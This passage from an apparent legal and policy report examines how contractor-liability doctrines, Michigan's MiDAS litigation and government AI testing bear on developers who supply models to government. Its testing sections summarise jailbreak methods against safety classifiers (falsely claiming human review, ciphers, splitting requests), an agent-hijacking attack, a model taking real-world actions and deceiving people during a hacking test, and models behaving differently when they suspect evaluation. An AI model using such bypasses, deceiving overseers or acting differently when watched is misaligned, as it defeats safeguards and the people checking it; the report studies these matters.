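If the developer knows that its model confuses fuse types, it has to tell the Army, unless the Army already knows. A general notice that the model "can make mistakes" is probably not enough. The Court required this warning so that officials would have the information relevant to their decision, and for a disposal team that means the kind of mistake, roughly how often it happens and what causes it. Publishing the information might be enough if the developer can show that the responsible officials read it, but sending it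 to the contracting officer is safer.

Removing refusals creates new dangers. Fine-tuning a model to answer questions about explosives may also make it more willing to answer questions about poisons. A developer that noticed this in testing and did not tell the government would risk losing the part of the defense it was most likely to win.

Boyle does not cover what a supplier must do about a fault it discovers after the government has approved the design. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, would fill part of this gap for the Pentagon by requiring companies that supply frontier models to report "materially concerning model behavior" they had not already disclosed. The term includes deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action. Companies would have seven days from discovery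 to report, and the Secretary of Defense would pass the reports to the contracting officer. Each report would give the company a dated record of its warning. A company that failed to report would breach its contract and weaken its defense.

The bill would also affect the first condition. Before the Pentagon used AI for its most sensitive purposes, such as supporting decisions about lethal targets, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested the system realistically and documented its known limitations and failure modes. This confirmation would be much better evidence of a considered decision than a test report alone. The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee.

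Injured people can also argue that the supplier failed to warn users, whether or not it warned the government, and the defense is harder to establish against this claim. The supplier must also show that the government stopped it from warning users, or imposed warning requirements that conflicted significantly with state law, according to a Mondaq article on the earplug ruling. A developer would be in a good position if the Army had told it to remove an on-screen notice asking users to check each answer against the manual, but not if the developer had never offered one.

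### Service members and combat zones

If the explosion had injured a soldier on the disposal team instead of the farmer, the soldier could not have sued the Army. In Feres v. United States (1950), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover injuries that arise from military service. The supplier is therefore often the only possible defendant, as Sikorsky was for Boyle's father. A supplier that pays damages to a soldier generally cannot recover the money from the government, because the Court extended Feres to such claims in Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States (1977).

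Some lower courts had based the contractor defense on Feres, reasoning that the government should not pay through higher prices what it need not pay directly. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that basis in Boyle. It found Feres too broad, because it bars every suit over an injury in service, including one caused by a stock helicopter, and too narrow, because it does not apply to civilians. Scalia gave the example of a civilian who sues the maker of a fighter plane over engine noise, which the Court thought state law should not be able to regulate.

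The Federal Tort Claims Act also bars suits against the government over the military's combatant activities in wartime. Contractors argued that this exception should protect them too, and in 2009 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed. In *Saleh v. Titan Corporation*, reproduced by FindLaw, Iraqis who alleged abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison sued CACI, which supplied interrogators to the US military, and Titan, which supplied interpreters. The trial judge had protected only Titan, because CACI's staff also answered to their own company. The appeals court protected both, holding that people could not sue a contractor over work that was integrated into combat activities while the military kept "command authority". The dissent argued that no act of Congress and no precedent barred the suits, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Opinion in Saleh v. Titan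 Corp. and CACI International*.

Some government contracts describe the results the government wants and let the contractor decide how to produce them. The court in Saleh said its rule would not protect contractors doing this kind of work, because the military does not have command authority over it. Most contracts for access to an AI model are of this kind.

The Supreme Court has now rejected the rule itself. On 12 November 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, an Afghan employee of a subcontractor to Fluor, set off a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist who had stopped to question Nayeb, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The military knew that Nayeb had been a member of the Taliban when it approved the employment. But Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* (2026) recounts that Fluor was responsible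 for supervising Nayeb and that an Army investigation blamed it for failing to do so. Nayeb had taken out tools the job did not require, used them to make the bomb on the base, and gone undetected for nearly an hour on the day of the attack.

Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law, and the lower courts rejected the suit under the same test as in Saleh. The U.S. Supreme Court vacated that ruling by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation* on 22 April 2026 and sent the case back to the appeals court. Fluor could still win, but it can no longer have the suit dismissed on this ground.

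Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that Boyle covers cases where the government "directed a contractor to do the very thing" that led to the suit. Fluor, however, had been instructed to supervise Nayeb. The majority also rejected the argument that the Constitution bars such suits simply by giving war powers to the federal government. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the trial would have judges and juries reassess the military's decision to employ Nayeb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026), the other appeals courts that used the command authority test, including the one that decided Saleh, can no longer use it.

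Miller & Chevalier, a law firm that advises contractors, objects that Boyle protects designs the government reviewed and approved, not only those it demanded. The firm has a point, because the first condition in Boyle requires only approval. Hencely did not overrule that condition, but lower courts may start to look for a government instruction. The developer of the commercial model would then be worse off, since at best the Army approved what the developer already sold. The developer of the fine-tuned model could still point to a written instruction on refusals. The firm advises contractors to collect evidence that the government approved how they carry out its policies, and AI developers have the same reason to do so.

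### Who should bear the loss

The main argument for the defense is that suppliers facing lawsuits over the government's own choices would refuse the work or charge more for it. This is fairly convincing for the fine-tuned model. The Army is the only customer for a version that answers questions about explosives, so the developer would have to recover any expected damages from that one contract and might prefer to decline it. The argument is much less convincing for the commercial model, because the developer sells it to many other customers and already carries the risk that its faults will injure someone.

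Brennan was not persuaded even for helicopters. He argued that liability gives manufacturers a reason to prevent accidents, and that if they build safer equipment, the government loses fewer people and may benefit overall. If contractors can pass nearly all the cost of lawsuits on to the government, he added, lawsuits should barely affect how they behave. He also noted that Congress had considered several bills to limit contractors' liability and passed none of them. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting separately, thought Congress should decide how to weigh an efficient procurement programme against the rights of injured people.

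Brennan also worried that approval might be just a rubber stamp from an official who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. That worry is greater for language models, because nobody can find a model's faults by inspecting its weights, whereas an experienced engineer could have seen from a drawing that the hatch opened the wrong way for a helicopter under water.

The strongest objection is that the injured person may have no one to sue. The farmer could sue the Army if the disposal team was careless, but probably not over the decisions to use the model or remove its refusals, because those are discretionary. If the harm came from a feature the Army had approved, Boyle might protect the developer too. Both protections rest on the same decision, so the more carefully the Army records that it weighed a risk, the less the farmer can recover from anyone. An injured soldier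 would at least have military medical care and disability benefits. The VFW (2026), a veterans' organisation, welcomed Hencely as restoring a way for injured service members to hold contractors to account.

### Indemnity and the SAFETY Act

The government can protect a supplier by agreeing to pay the damages itself, so the injured person is still compensated. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets certain agencies make such promises in contracts connected with national defense. It is one of the few exceptions to the Anti-Deficiency Act's ban on open-ended commitments. The contract must define the risk, which has to be unusually hazardous or nuclear, and the indemnity covers only losses that insurance does not. It does not protect a contractor whose senior managers acted in bad faith or committed wilful misconduct. The Army used the law in the late 1990s to indemnify the maker of its anthrax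 vaccine.

An indemnity would suit the bomb-disposal model reasonably well, because insurers may refuse the risk and the hazard is easy to describe. It would be hard to justify for an assistant that drafts letters. Miller & Chevalier suggests that contractors ask about indemnity when insurance is unavailable or insufficient. No agency is publicly known to have granted an indemnity for a general-purpose AI model, although the terms of classified contracts would not normally be public.

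The SAFETY Act of 2002 is an unusual case in which government review directly reduces a supplier's liability, here for sellers of anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security examines a product and may designate it. Designation limits the seller's liability to an agreed amount of insurance and rules out punitive damages. After a further review of the design, the department may also certify the product. Courts must then presume that the government contractor defense applies, even to sales to private customers, unless the seller obtained the certification through fraud or wilful misconduct. These protections apply only to claims arising from an event that the Secretary of Homeland Security has declared an act of terrorism.

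The department has designated some products that use machine learning, including ZeroEyes software that looks for guns in security camera footage. No general-purpose language model is publicly known to have a designation. A developer that obtained one would automatically lose it if an update significantly changed the model without the department's approval.

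## Michigan's automated fraud system: a state and its vendors in court

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. Many of the decisions were wrong, and the agency took tax refunds and wages based on them. Claimants sued the agency, its officials and the companies that had helped build the system, in lawsuits that lasted until January 2024. The companies replied that the agency had written the rules.

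MiDAS was rule-based software, not a language model. Anyone who had its fixed if-then rules, known as logic trees, could work out in advance what it would do in a given case. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the main federal suit, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence."

### How MiDAS reached a finding

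MiDAS compared each person's benefits with the wages that employers had reported for the same quarter. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, the system spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a dissenting Sixth Circuit judge gave the example of a woman who draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would credit her with $100 for every week of the quarter, so her January benefits would look improper.

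The system then sent a questionnaire, or an email telling the person to check an online account. The form did not use the word "fraud". It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, but MiDAS ignored the answer "no". It also asked why the person had felt entitled to benefits and listed possible answers. Choosing "I needed the money" or the answer that someone else had filed the claim led to a finding of fraud. So did failing to reply within 10 days, or 14 for people who used paper mail. Because MiDAS searched up to six years back, many of these people had long since stopped drawing benefits, and some letters went to old addresses.

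Under Michigan law, fraud has to be intentional, but MiDAS could not assess intent. After a fraud finding, the agency demanded the benefits back with interest, plus a penalty that was usually four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff in the federal suit, received a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. If a person did not appeal within 30 days or pay, the agency could seize their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

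Staff made some of the findings, but they applied the same logic trees as the software, so a person who had not replied was found to have committed fraud either way.

### Who wrote the rules, and who checked them

In August 2011 the state hired FAST Enterprises, a software company, to adapt its off-the-shelf GenTAX product. The agency supplied the logic trees, and FAST coded the agency's rules into the software. Clayton Tierney, the agency manager who led the project, testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting firm, helped the state write its request for bids, advised on fraud policy and then managed the project on site. Bridge Michigan (2024) put the cost of MiDAS at $52 million.

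CSG's advice had a large effect on the rules. It recommended spreading earnings across weeks and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. The request for bids called for software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". CSG also advised having an examiner review the system's recommendations and making clear in the questionnaire that it was about fraud, but the agency did neither.

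The court opinions describe a good deal of checking before launch. CSG tracked the schedule, the budget and whether the system did what the agency had asked for. The agency's legal department, head of policy and director reviewed draft forms. But the opinions mention no test of whether the findings were correct, and the manager whose team drafted the forms could not recall anyone discussing whether the forms gave people due process. MiDAS would probably have passed a test against its specification, because it did apply the logic trees. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, testified that apart from the odd hiccup "it did what we thought it was to do".

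A very small test of the results would have exposed the problem. If half of the fraud findings were wrong, as the plaintiffs later argued, an examiner who properly investigated 10 of them, chosen at random, would have had less than a one in 1,000 chance of finding no errors. That might have taken a day, whereas finding a language model's rare fabrications takes thousands of test questions.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's own policy group, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees for fraud and that the agency had not listened. It is unclear whether he told Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both.

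### How many findings were wrong

MiDAS played some part in the fraud cases of 67,740 people, according to a spreadsheet that the state produced for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency estimated that about 14.8% of its fraud findings from the period might have been fully automatic. That estimate presumably leaves out cases in which an employee took one of the steps, even if the logic trees determined the result.

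The most widely quoted error rate is 93%. According to the Sixth Circuit dissent, the state's Auditor General selected 22,427 automatic findings for review, and 93% of them, or nearly 20,900, involved no fraud. The dissent added that this figure has since been questioned. The plaintiffs claimed only that at least half of all the findings were faulty.

The agency's later review is firmer evidence. In February 2017 the agency settled an earlier federal suit, Zynda v. Arwood, by agreeing to re-examine its fraud findings from the automated period. Its examiners overturned every finding based on a claimant's failure to reply. This shows that the agency lacked evidence of fraud in those cases, though not that every claimant was honest. Two plaintiffs in the Cahoo suit later signed judgments admitting fraud, though one of them still maintained that she had reported the wrong wages by mistake.

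The auditor also found that people had great difficulty challenging a fraud finding. Over 90% of calls to the number printed on the notices went unanswered. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to Fox 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identified.

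### The federal suit against officials and vendors

States are largely immune from damages claims in federal court, so the plaintiffs in the Cahoo suit, filed in March 2017, named nineteen agency employees and three contractors instead. They sued under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting with a state's authority. Private companies can be sued under it if they work closely enough with the state.

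In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, allowed only the claim that the defendants had deprived people of property without adequate notice or a hearing. The court rejected an attempt to blame the software, remarking that "MiDAS did not create itself". In December 2020 Lawson refused to let the plaintiffs represent all 67,740 people, largely because some had received notices and others had not. That left a handful of individuals suing a few officials, FAST and CSG.

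The companies argued that they could not have caused the harm because the agency had set the rules and made the findings. They cited cases in which a private party was liable only if it had some control over the official's decision. In a March 2021 ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Judge Lawson instead asked whether the agency's conduct was foreseeable. CSG had recommended much of that conduct, so a jury could find that it was foreseeable.

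FAST had the better argument, and Lawson acknowledged that FAST might have had minimal control over the policies it coded. But FAST's contract made it responsible for ensuring that the questionnaires and notices met federal and state requirements when delivered, and it had told the state that its product would comply with the law. Witnesses also disagreed about whether its employees had helped write the forms. Lawson left both companies facing trial.

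FAST then argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. This argument resembles the government contractor defense from Boyle, but that defense displaces state law, and the claim against FAST was federal. Lawson held that good faith protects a company that relied on a law courts later struck down, not one that relied on a customer's orders. Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and software was plainly not a representative.

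CSG also monitored MiDAS's performance after launch, and Lawson counted this against it, reasoning that the monitoring should have alerted it to the problem. The same reasoning might help an AI developer that cannot see into a classified network, since it has no logs that could alert it. It would hurt a developer that receives logs and does not read them, and it gives companies some reason to avoid receiving them.

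The officials did better than the companies. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit gave the last two officials in the case, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right. By then it was clear that the four remaining plaintiffs had finished drawing benefits before the agency accused them of fraud. The agency took their money only months or years later, after sending notices and offering an appeal, and no precedent clearly prohibited that. The majority said, though, that letting a program make findings about a person's intent "does not make sense". The dissent thought that the fraud finding itself had deprived the plaintiffs of property, so a later appeal came too late.

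Private companies cannot claim qualified immunity, so FAST and CSG were still defendants after the officials who approved the system had left the case. Muyskens (2024) reported in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* that the contractors settled and the plaintiffs dropped the suit in January 2024. No jury decided whether the agency's control over the rules excused the vendors.

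Lawson's decision does not bind other courts, and it would not apply directly to a federal purchase such as Elsa, because Section 1983 covers people who act with a state's authority. In Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko (2001), the Supreme Court refused to allow an equivalent damages claim against a company working for a federal agency. An AI developer is therefore more exposed to such claims when it sells to a state or a city than when it sells to a federal agency.

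### The state suit, and who paid

In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed it $19,910. He protested before the deadline, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money. He and others sued only the agency, in Michigan's Court of Claims, which hears cases against the state.

The agency argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late and that Michigan law offered no damages for this kind of wrong. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six-month deadline for bringing a claim ran from when the agency took a person's property, so one of the three named plaintiffs had sued too late. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the court ruled against the agency on damages by four votes to three. It held that people can recover money from the state for violations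 of the Michigan constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy exists. Two of the dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right.

The court also held that the state is responsible for its agents' actions whether or not they were following official policy. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote for the majority that a state that violates constitutional rights must answer for the resulting damage, according to the Associated Press' *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022). Nobody therefore needed to establish how much of MiDAS was the agency's work and how much was FAST's, because the agency had used the system to take people's money, and hiring a company to build it was not a defense.

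The state settled for $20 million, which the legislature had set aside. Judge Douglas Shapiro gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). About 3,200 people shared the money, an average of about $6,250 each before any lawyers' fees. Shapiro said the settlement repaid them at least in full.

The agency had first estimated that automatic findings affected more than 40,000 people, so most of them got nothing from this settlement. The six-month limit probably explains much of the gap. Some of those left out had their findings overturned in the Zynda review, but the Zynda settlement did not compensate them for bankruptcy or ruined credit. Michigan might have tried to recover part of the $20 million from FAST because the company had promised legal compliance, though FAST would have answered that the unlawful parts came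 from the agency's own logic trees.

### When a contract separates what each side knows

The agency knew its own rules, and FAST's employees worked alongside its staff during development, so neither could easily claim ignorance. Buyers of machine-learning systems often know much less. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Fairness Theatre* at a public college in Ontario, using software that predicts which students are likely to drop out so that advisers can help them.

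Colleges usually buy these early-warning systems. The vendor chooses the data, the definition of success and the training method, and its contract generally bars the college from inspecting or changing the model. The college can feed in different data or adjust the scores that come out. The vendor does not see how advisers use the scores. The researchers describe an adviser with a list of forty flagged students. One is coping well but takes up an appointment because the model flagged her based on her postcode and family background, while an international student who is struggling never appears on the list. The adviser cannot find out why the model flagged one and missed the other, and the vendor may never hear about either student.

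The researchers tested what a college could do from this position. They built their own prediction system from 168,550 student records and applied six published methods for making its results fairer without access to the model's internals. Most of the methods adjust the scores or the cut-off for different groups of students. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them, and two of the methods favoured groups that were already doing well, because they treated a group's size as a sign of disadvantage. A college could therefore report better fairness figures while advisers still missed the same students. The study used one college's data and simulated contract limits, so its findings are suggestive rather than conclusive about commercial products.

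An agency that buys a language model through an integrator is closer to the college's position than to Michigan's. The model has no written rules for the agency to read, and the developer may not know what decisions staff base on the model's answers. Under Lawson's approach, an injured person would have to show that the developer could have foreseen how the agency would use the model. The developer could respond that its contract kept it from finding out. The agency could argue that it had no way to see the fault, but it would still have to pay if Michigan's rule applied.

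## Government evaluators that test models they are not buying

Two government bodies test language models that they do not plan to buy: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in the United Kingdom. They look for dangers to the public and to national security, whereas Michigan, as a customer, checked whether MiDAS did what the agency had ordered. Neither body can stop a release. No official orders, accepts or approves anything when the testing ends, so the testing moves almost no responsibility away from the developer. A developer might still cite the testing in a lawsuit as evidence that it took care, although an injured person could sometimes use the same records against the developer.

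### What the agreements provide

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with it, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda gave the institute access to new models before and after their release, and the institute planned to send the companies feedback jointly with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

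Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. The two older agreements had by then been renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure what a model can do without restrictions. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers can presumably use threat information that they could not send to a company's servers.

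The developer receives the findings and decides what to do about them, since NIST describes the resulting improvements as voluntary. Officials from other agencies may join an evaluation, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. NIST also wants the results to help the government compare American models with foreign ones.

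NIST's announcement does not mention approval, publication or liability. The agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may advertise a good result, or who would pay if a test caused harm. CAISI can publish when it wants to. In 2024 it and UK AISI jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and issued a technical report (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*).

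UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. It tests models before and after release, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. UK AISI says it works with developers to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help the companies secure their systems.

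The British institute publishes more about its overall findings. Its first trends report found that testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried. But finding a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, took them minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one. The report does not aim to recommend policy, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. An agency deciding whether to buy a model would learn from the trends report that safeguards are improving and that none is reliable, but not whether that model suits its work.

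### What the testers found and what the companies fixed

The most detailed account of the testing is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic had both bodies attack its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get harmful material out of Claude. It gave them models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents and a list of known weaknesses. Testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew how close each attack had come.

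The testers found that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the material could get a request past the filters entirely. Other attacks hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into harmless-looking fragments. Anthropic patched the false-review weakness, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. The testers also built a program that improved a weak attack step by step until it worked as a universal jailbreak.

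CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for a user, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could have controlled the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Starting in May 2025, UK AISI also tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse roughly every week.

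Everyone who has described the partnership, including CAISI, has an interest in it looking productive. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* credits the joint tests with concrete security improvements. But the companies describe specific faults in their own products, which makes their accounts more believable.

Most of these repairs changed the filters and software around the model rather than its weights, so the testing could make the public version of Claude safer without changing a copy that an agency runs on its own network.

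The testing itself can also cause harm. In 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models and, as was their standard practice at the time, had left internet access on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

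In one of the institute's tests, an Anthropic agent studied the profiles of real people, created false online identities and sent messages to get harmful code approved on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Human reviewers noticed and stopped it, according to *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*, a report by Turkey's public broadcaster, TRT Haber. Anthropic said the test did not reflect its released models because the normal safeguards were off. OpenAI gave a similar response about one of its models, which had also behaved deceptively in the institute's testing.

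The companies are right that the set-up was artificial, but a developer that dismisses a bad result for that reason will find it harder to rely on a good result from a similar set-up. It is also unclear who would have had to compensate the people affected. Anthropic trained the model, but UK AISI was operating it and chose the settings, much as an agency does after handover.

### Why a buyer cannot borrow the result

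If CAISI had tested the version of Claude that the FDA used in Elsa, its testers would probably have checked whether it could help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon. They would have had little reason to ask it for FDA guidance documents, so they would not have discovered that it made some up. They would also have tested it without the instructions and document search that Deloitte added. A clean result would have been good news for the public but almost no use to an FDA reviewer drafting a letter.

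Testing the whole system is harder than testing the model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, said that each step from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said in the same article that it was very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested.

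An agency that is buying a model can also use its contract to reject the model, demand a repair or ask for a lower price. CAISI has no contract to buy the model, so it has none of these powers, and the developer is free to release a model that did badly in its tests. The General Services Administration's tests of Grok and the Pentagon's tests of Claude, covered in later sections, were done by government customers.

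An evaluator's test does little for a developer relying on the Boyle defense, because Boyle requires officials to have approved reasonably precise specifications and CAISI approves none. The test might help a little with the duty to disclose known dangers, since the government knows about any fault its own testers found. But a court might not consider it enough that a CAISI employee knew of the fault, or that it came up at a taskforce meeting, if the officials who deployed the model never heard of it. The agreement or classification rules might also stop the developer from forwarding CAISI's findings to the contracting officer.

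### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, created a second route for testing models before release, this one for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring that ability and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

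Developers can volunteer to have a model assessed. If the model is covered, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer can then jointly choose which partners, such as critical infrastructure operators, get early access to strengthen their defences.

The order states that nothing in its testing section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. It creates no rights enforceable in court and gives no protection from liability. Developers that took part could therefore say that the government had examined their models, but not that it had cleared them.

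Taking part may be less optional in practice than it looks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the order voluntary in form but notes how much machinery it creates, including the classified benchmarks and the review period. TechTarget, a technology news site, suggested that taking part might become an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. Agencies could then pressure a developer without having to approve its model.

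*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said the voluntary framework for testing AI models was ready by its August deadline. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary promise to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

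The NSA's finding that a model is covered may do the developer more harm than good in court, because the developer would then know that its model is unusually good at hacking. If a criminal later used the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital would argue that the developer could foresee the attack. Foreseeability was also the reason CSG and FAST remained defendants in the Michigan case.

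Two days after the order, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said AI companies had a responsibility "to be careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reports that Michael was worried about models with the power of cyber weapons, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Michael was talking about what companies release, not about models running on the Pentagon's own networks, and the remark has no legal force. But it seems to conflict with the idea that government testing relieves developers of responsibility, because the government had just offered to test these models and Michael still expected the companies to make them safe.

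### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves in roughly the same way in real use, which is becoming harder to assume. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers one pre-release test in which, in 96% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than usual. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, researchers whose study OpenAI relied on, compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test runs, but in only 5% to 24% of the real cases.

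A model's success seems to have depended most on what it took the test to be measuring. When its reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in its input, it succeeded 23% of the time. The study covered only six models and could match tests with real cases only approximately, but it suggests that an evaluator cannot correct for the problem simply by assuming that models behave worse in real use than in tests.

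This makes a clean test weaker evidence. In the earlier example, 1,000 questions without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.3%. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a test in 800 of those runs. If those 800 runs are no evidence of how the model behaves in real use, only 200 count, and the limit rises to about 1.5%. At 100,000 questions a day, that raises the limit from about 300 failures a day to about 1,500. The higher limit is probably too pessimistic, because a model that suspects a test may often behave normally, but nobody can say by how much without records of real use.

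OpenAI could make its comparison because it had Codex records. When a model runs on a disconnected government network, the developer has no such records, and CAISI has them only if the agency shares them, so the agency may be the only party able to check whether the model behaves as it did in the test. OpenAI also says newer models notice inconsistencies in simulated tasks more easily, so a test that was realistic for one generation may look artificial to the next. An agency that reuses a test on each new version may learn less from it each time.

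### Testing as evidence of reasonable care

Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take the care a reasonable company would have taken. No court appears to have decided how much government testing counts towards meeting that standard. A developer could probably tell a jury that it gave its model to expert government testers and fixed what they found. This would be relevant evidence of care but would be unlikely to decide the case on its own.

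Following good industry practice does not prove that a company was careful. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tugs had them, but the court said a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. Five of the largest American AI developers now have agreements with CAISI, so taking part in its testing may show only that a company does what its rivals do, though a large developer that refused might look careless.

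Even when an agency can refuse to approve a product, its review protects the maker from state-law suits only in some cases. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a heart catheter that the FDA had approved after a full safety review, because an act of Congress stops states from adding their own requirements for medical devices. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), it had allowed a suit over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared only because it resembled devices already on the market. CAISI's testing is further from approval than either kind of FDA review, and no statute gives it a similar effect. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and for CAISI to have a stronger role. But even mandatory testing would not protect developers from state-law suits unless Congress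 said so or the testing law clearly conflicted with those suits.

How much the evidence helps depends mostly on whether the testers looked for the kind of fault that caused the harm. If an attacker hijacked ChatGPT Agent by a new method, OpenAI could show that it had invited CAISI to look for this sort of attack and had fixed the earlier flaws within a day. That would be fairly persuasive. The same testing would be almost irrelevant if a drug company sued over an invented guidance document.

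The evidence could also help the injured person. If CAISI had reported the flaw and the developer had released the product anyway, the report would prove that the company knew. As with the monitoring records in the Michigan case, that possibility gives developers some reason to avoid learning about flaws in their products. The Future of Life Institute's template bill would give them a reason to test, since a developer that tested too little would be easier to sue.

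Neither side may be able to use the results if they are classified. A developer might be able to tell the jury that a test took place but not what it found, and jurors would have good reason to give that little weight.

Testing before release also leaves open what the developer should do after handover. Suppose CAISI reports a new jailbreak, and the developer updates its public service within a day but does not tell an agency that runs an older copy on a closed network. Someone then uses the jailbreak on the agency's copy and injures a third party. The quick update would show that the developer knew how to fix the fault, and the injured person would ask why it had not warned the one customer whose copy it could not update directly.

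## Grok in federal use and the government's own tests

CAISI cannot stop an agency from buying a model that did badly in its tests, but the agency's own officials can. The US government went ahead with Grok, the family of language models made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after its own staff had reportedly warned against it. A buyer that knew about a fault has a weaker claim against the supplier than one that didn't. It is less clear how the buyer's knowledge affects claims by people outside the contract.

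### How the government bought Grok

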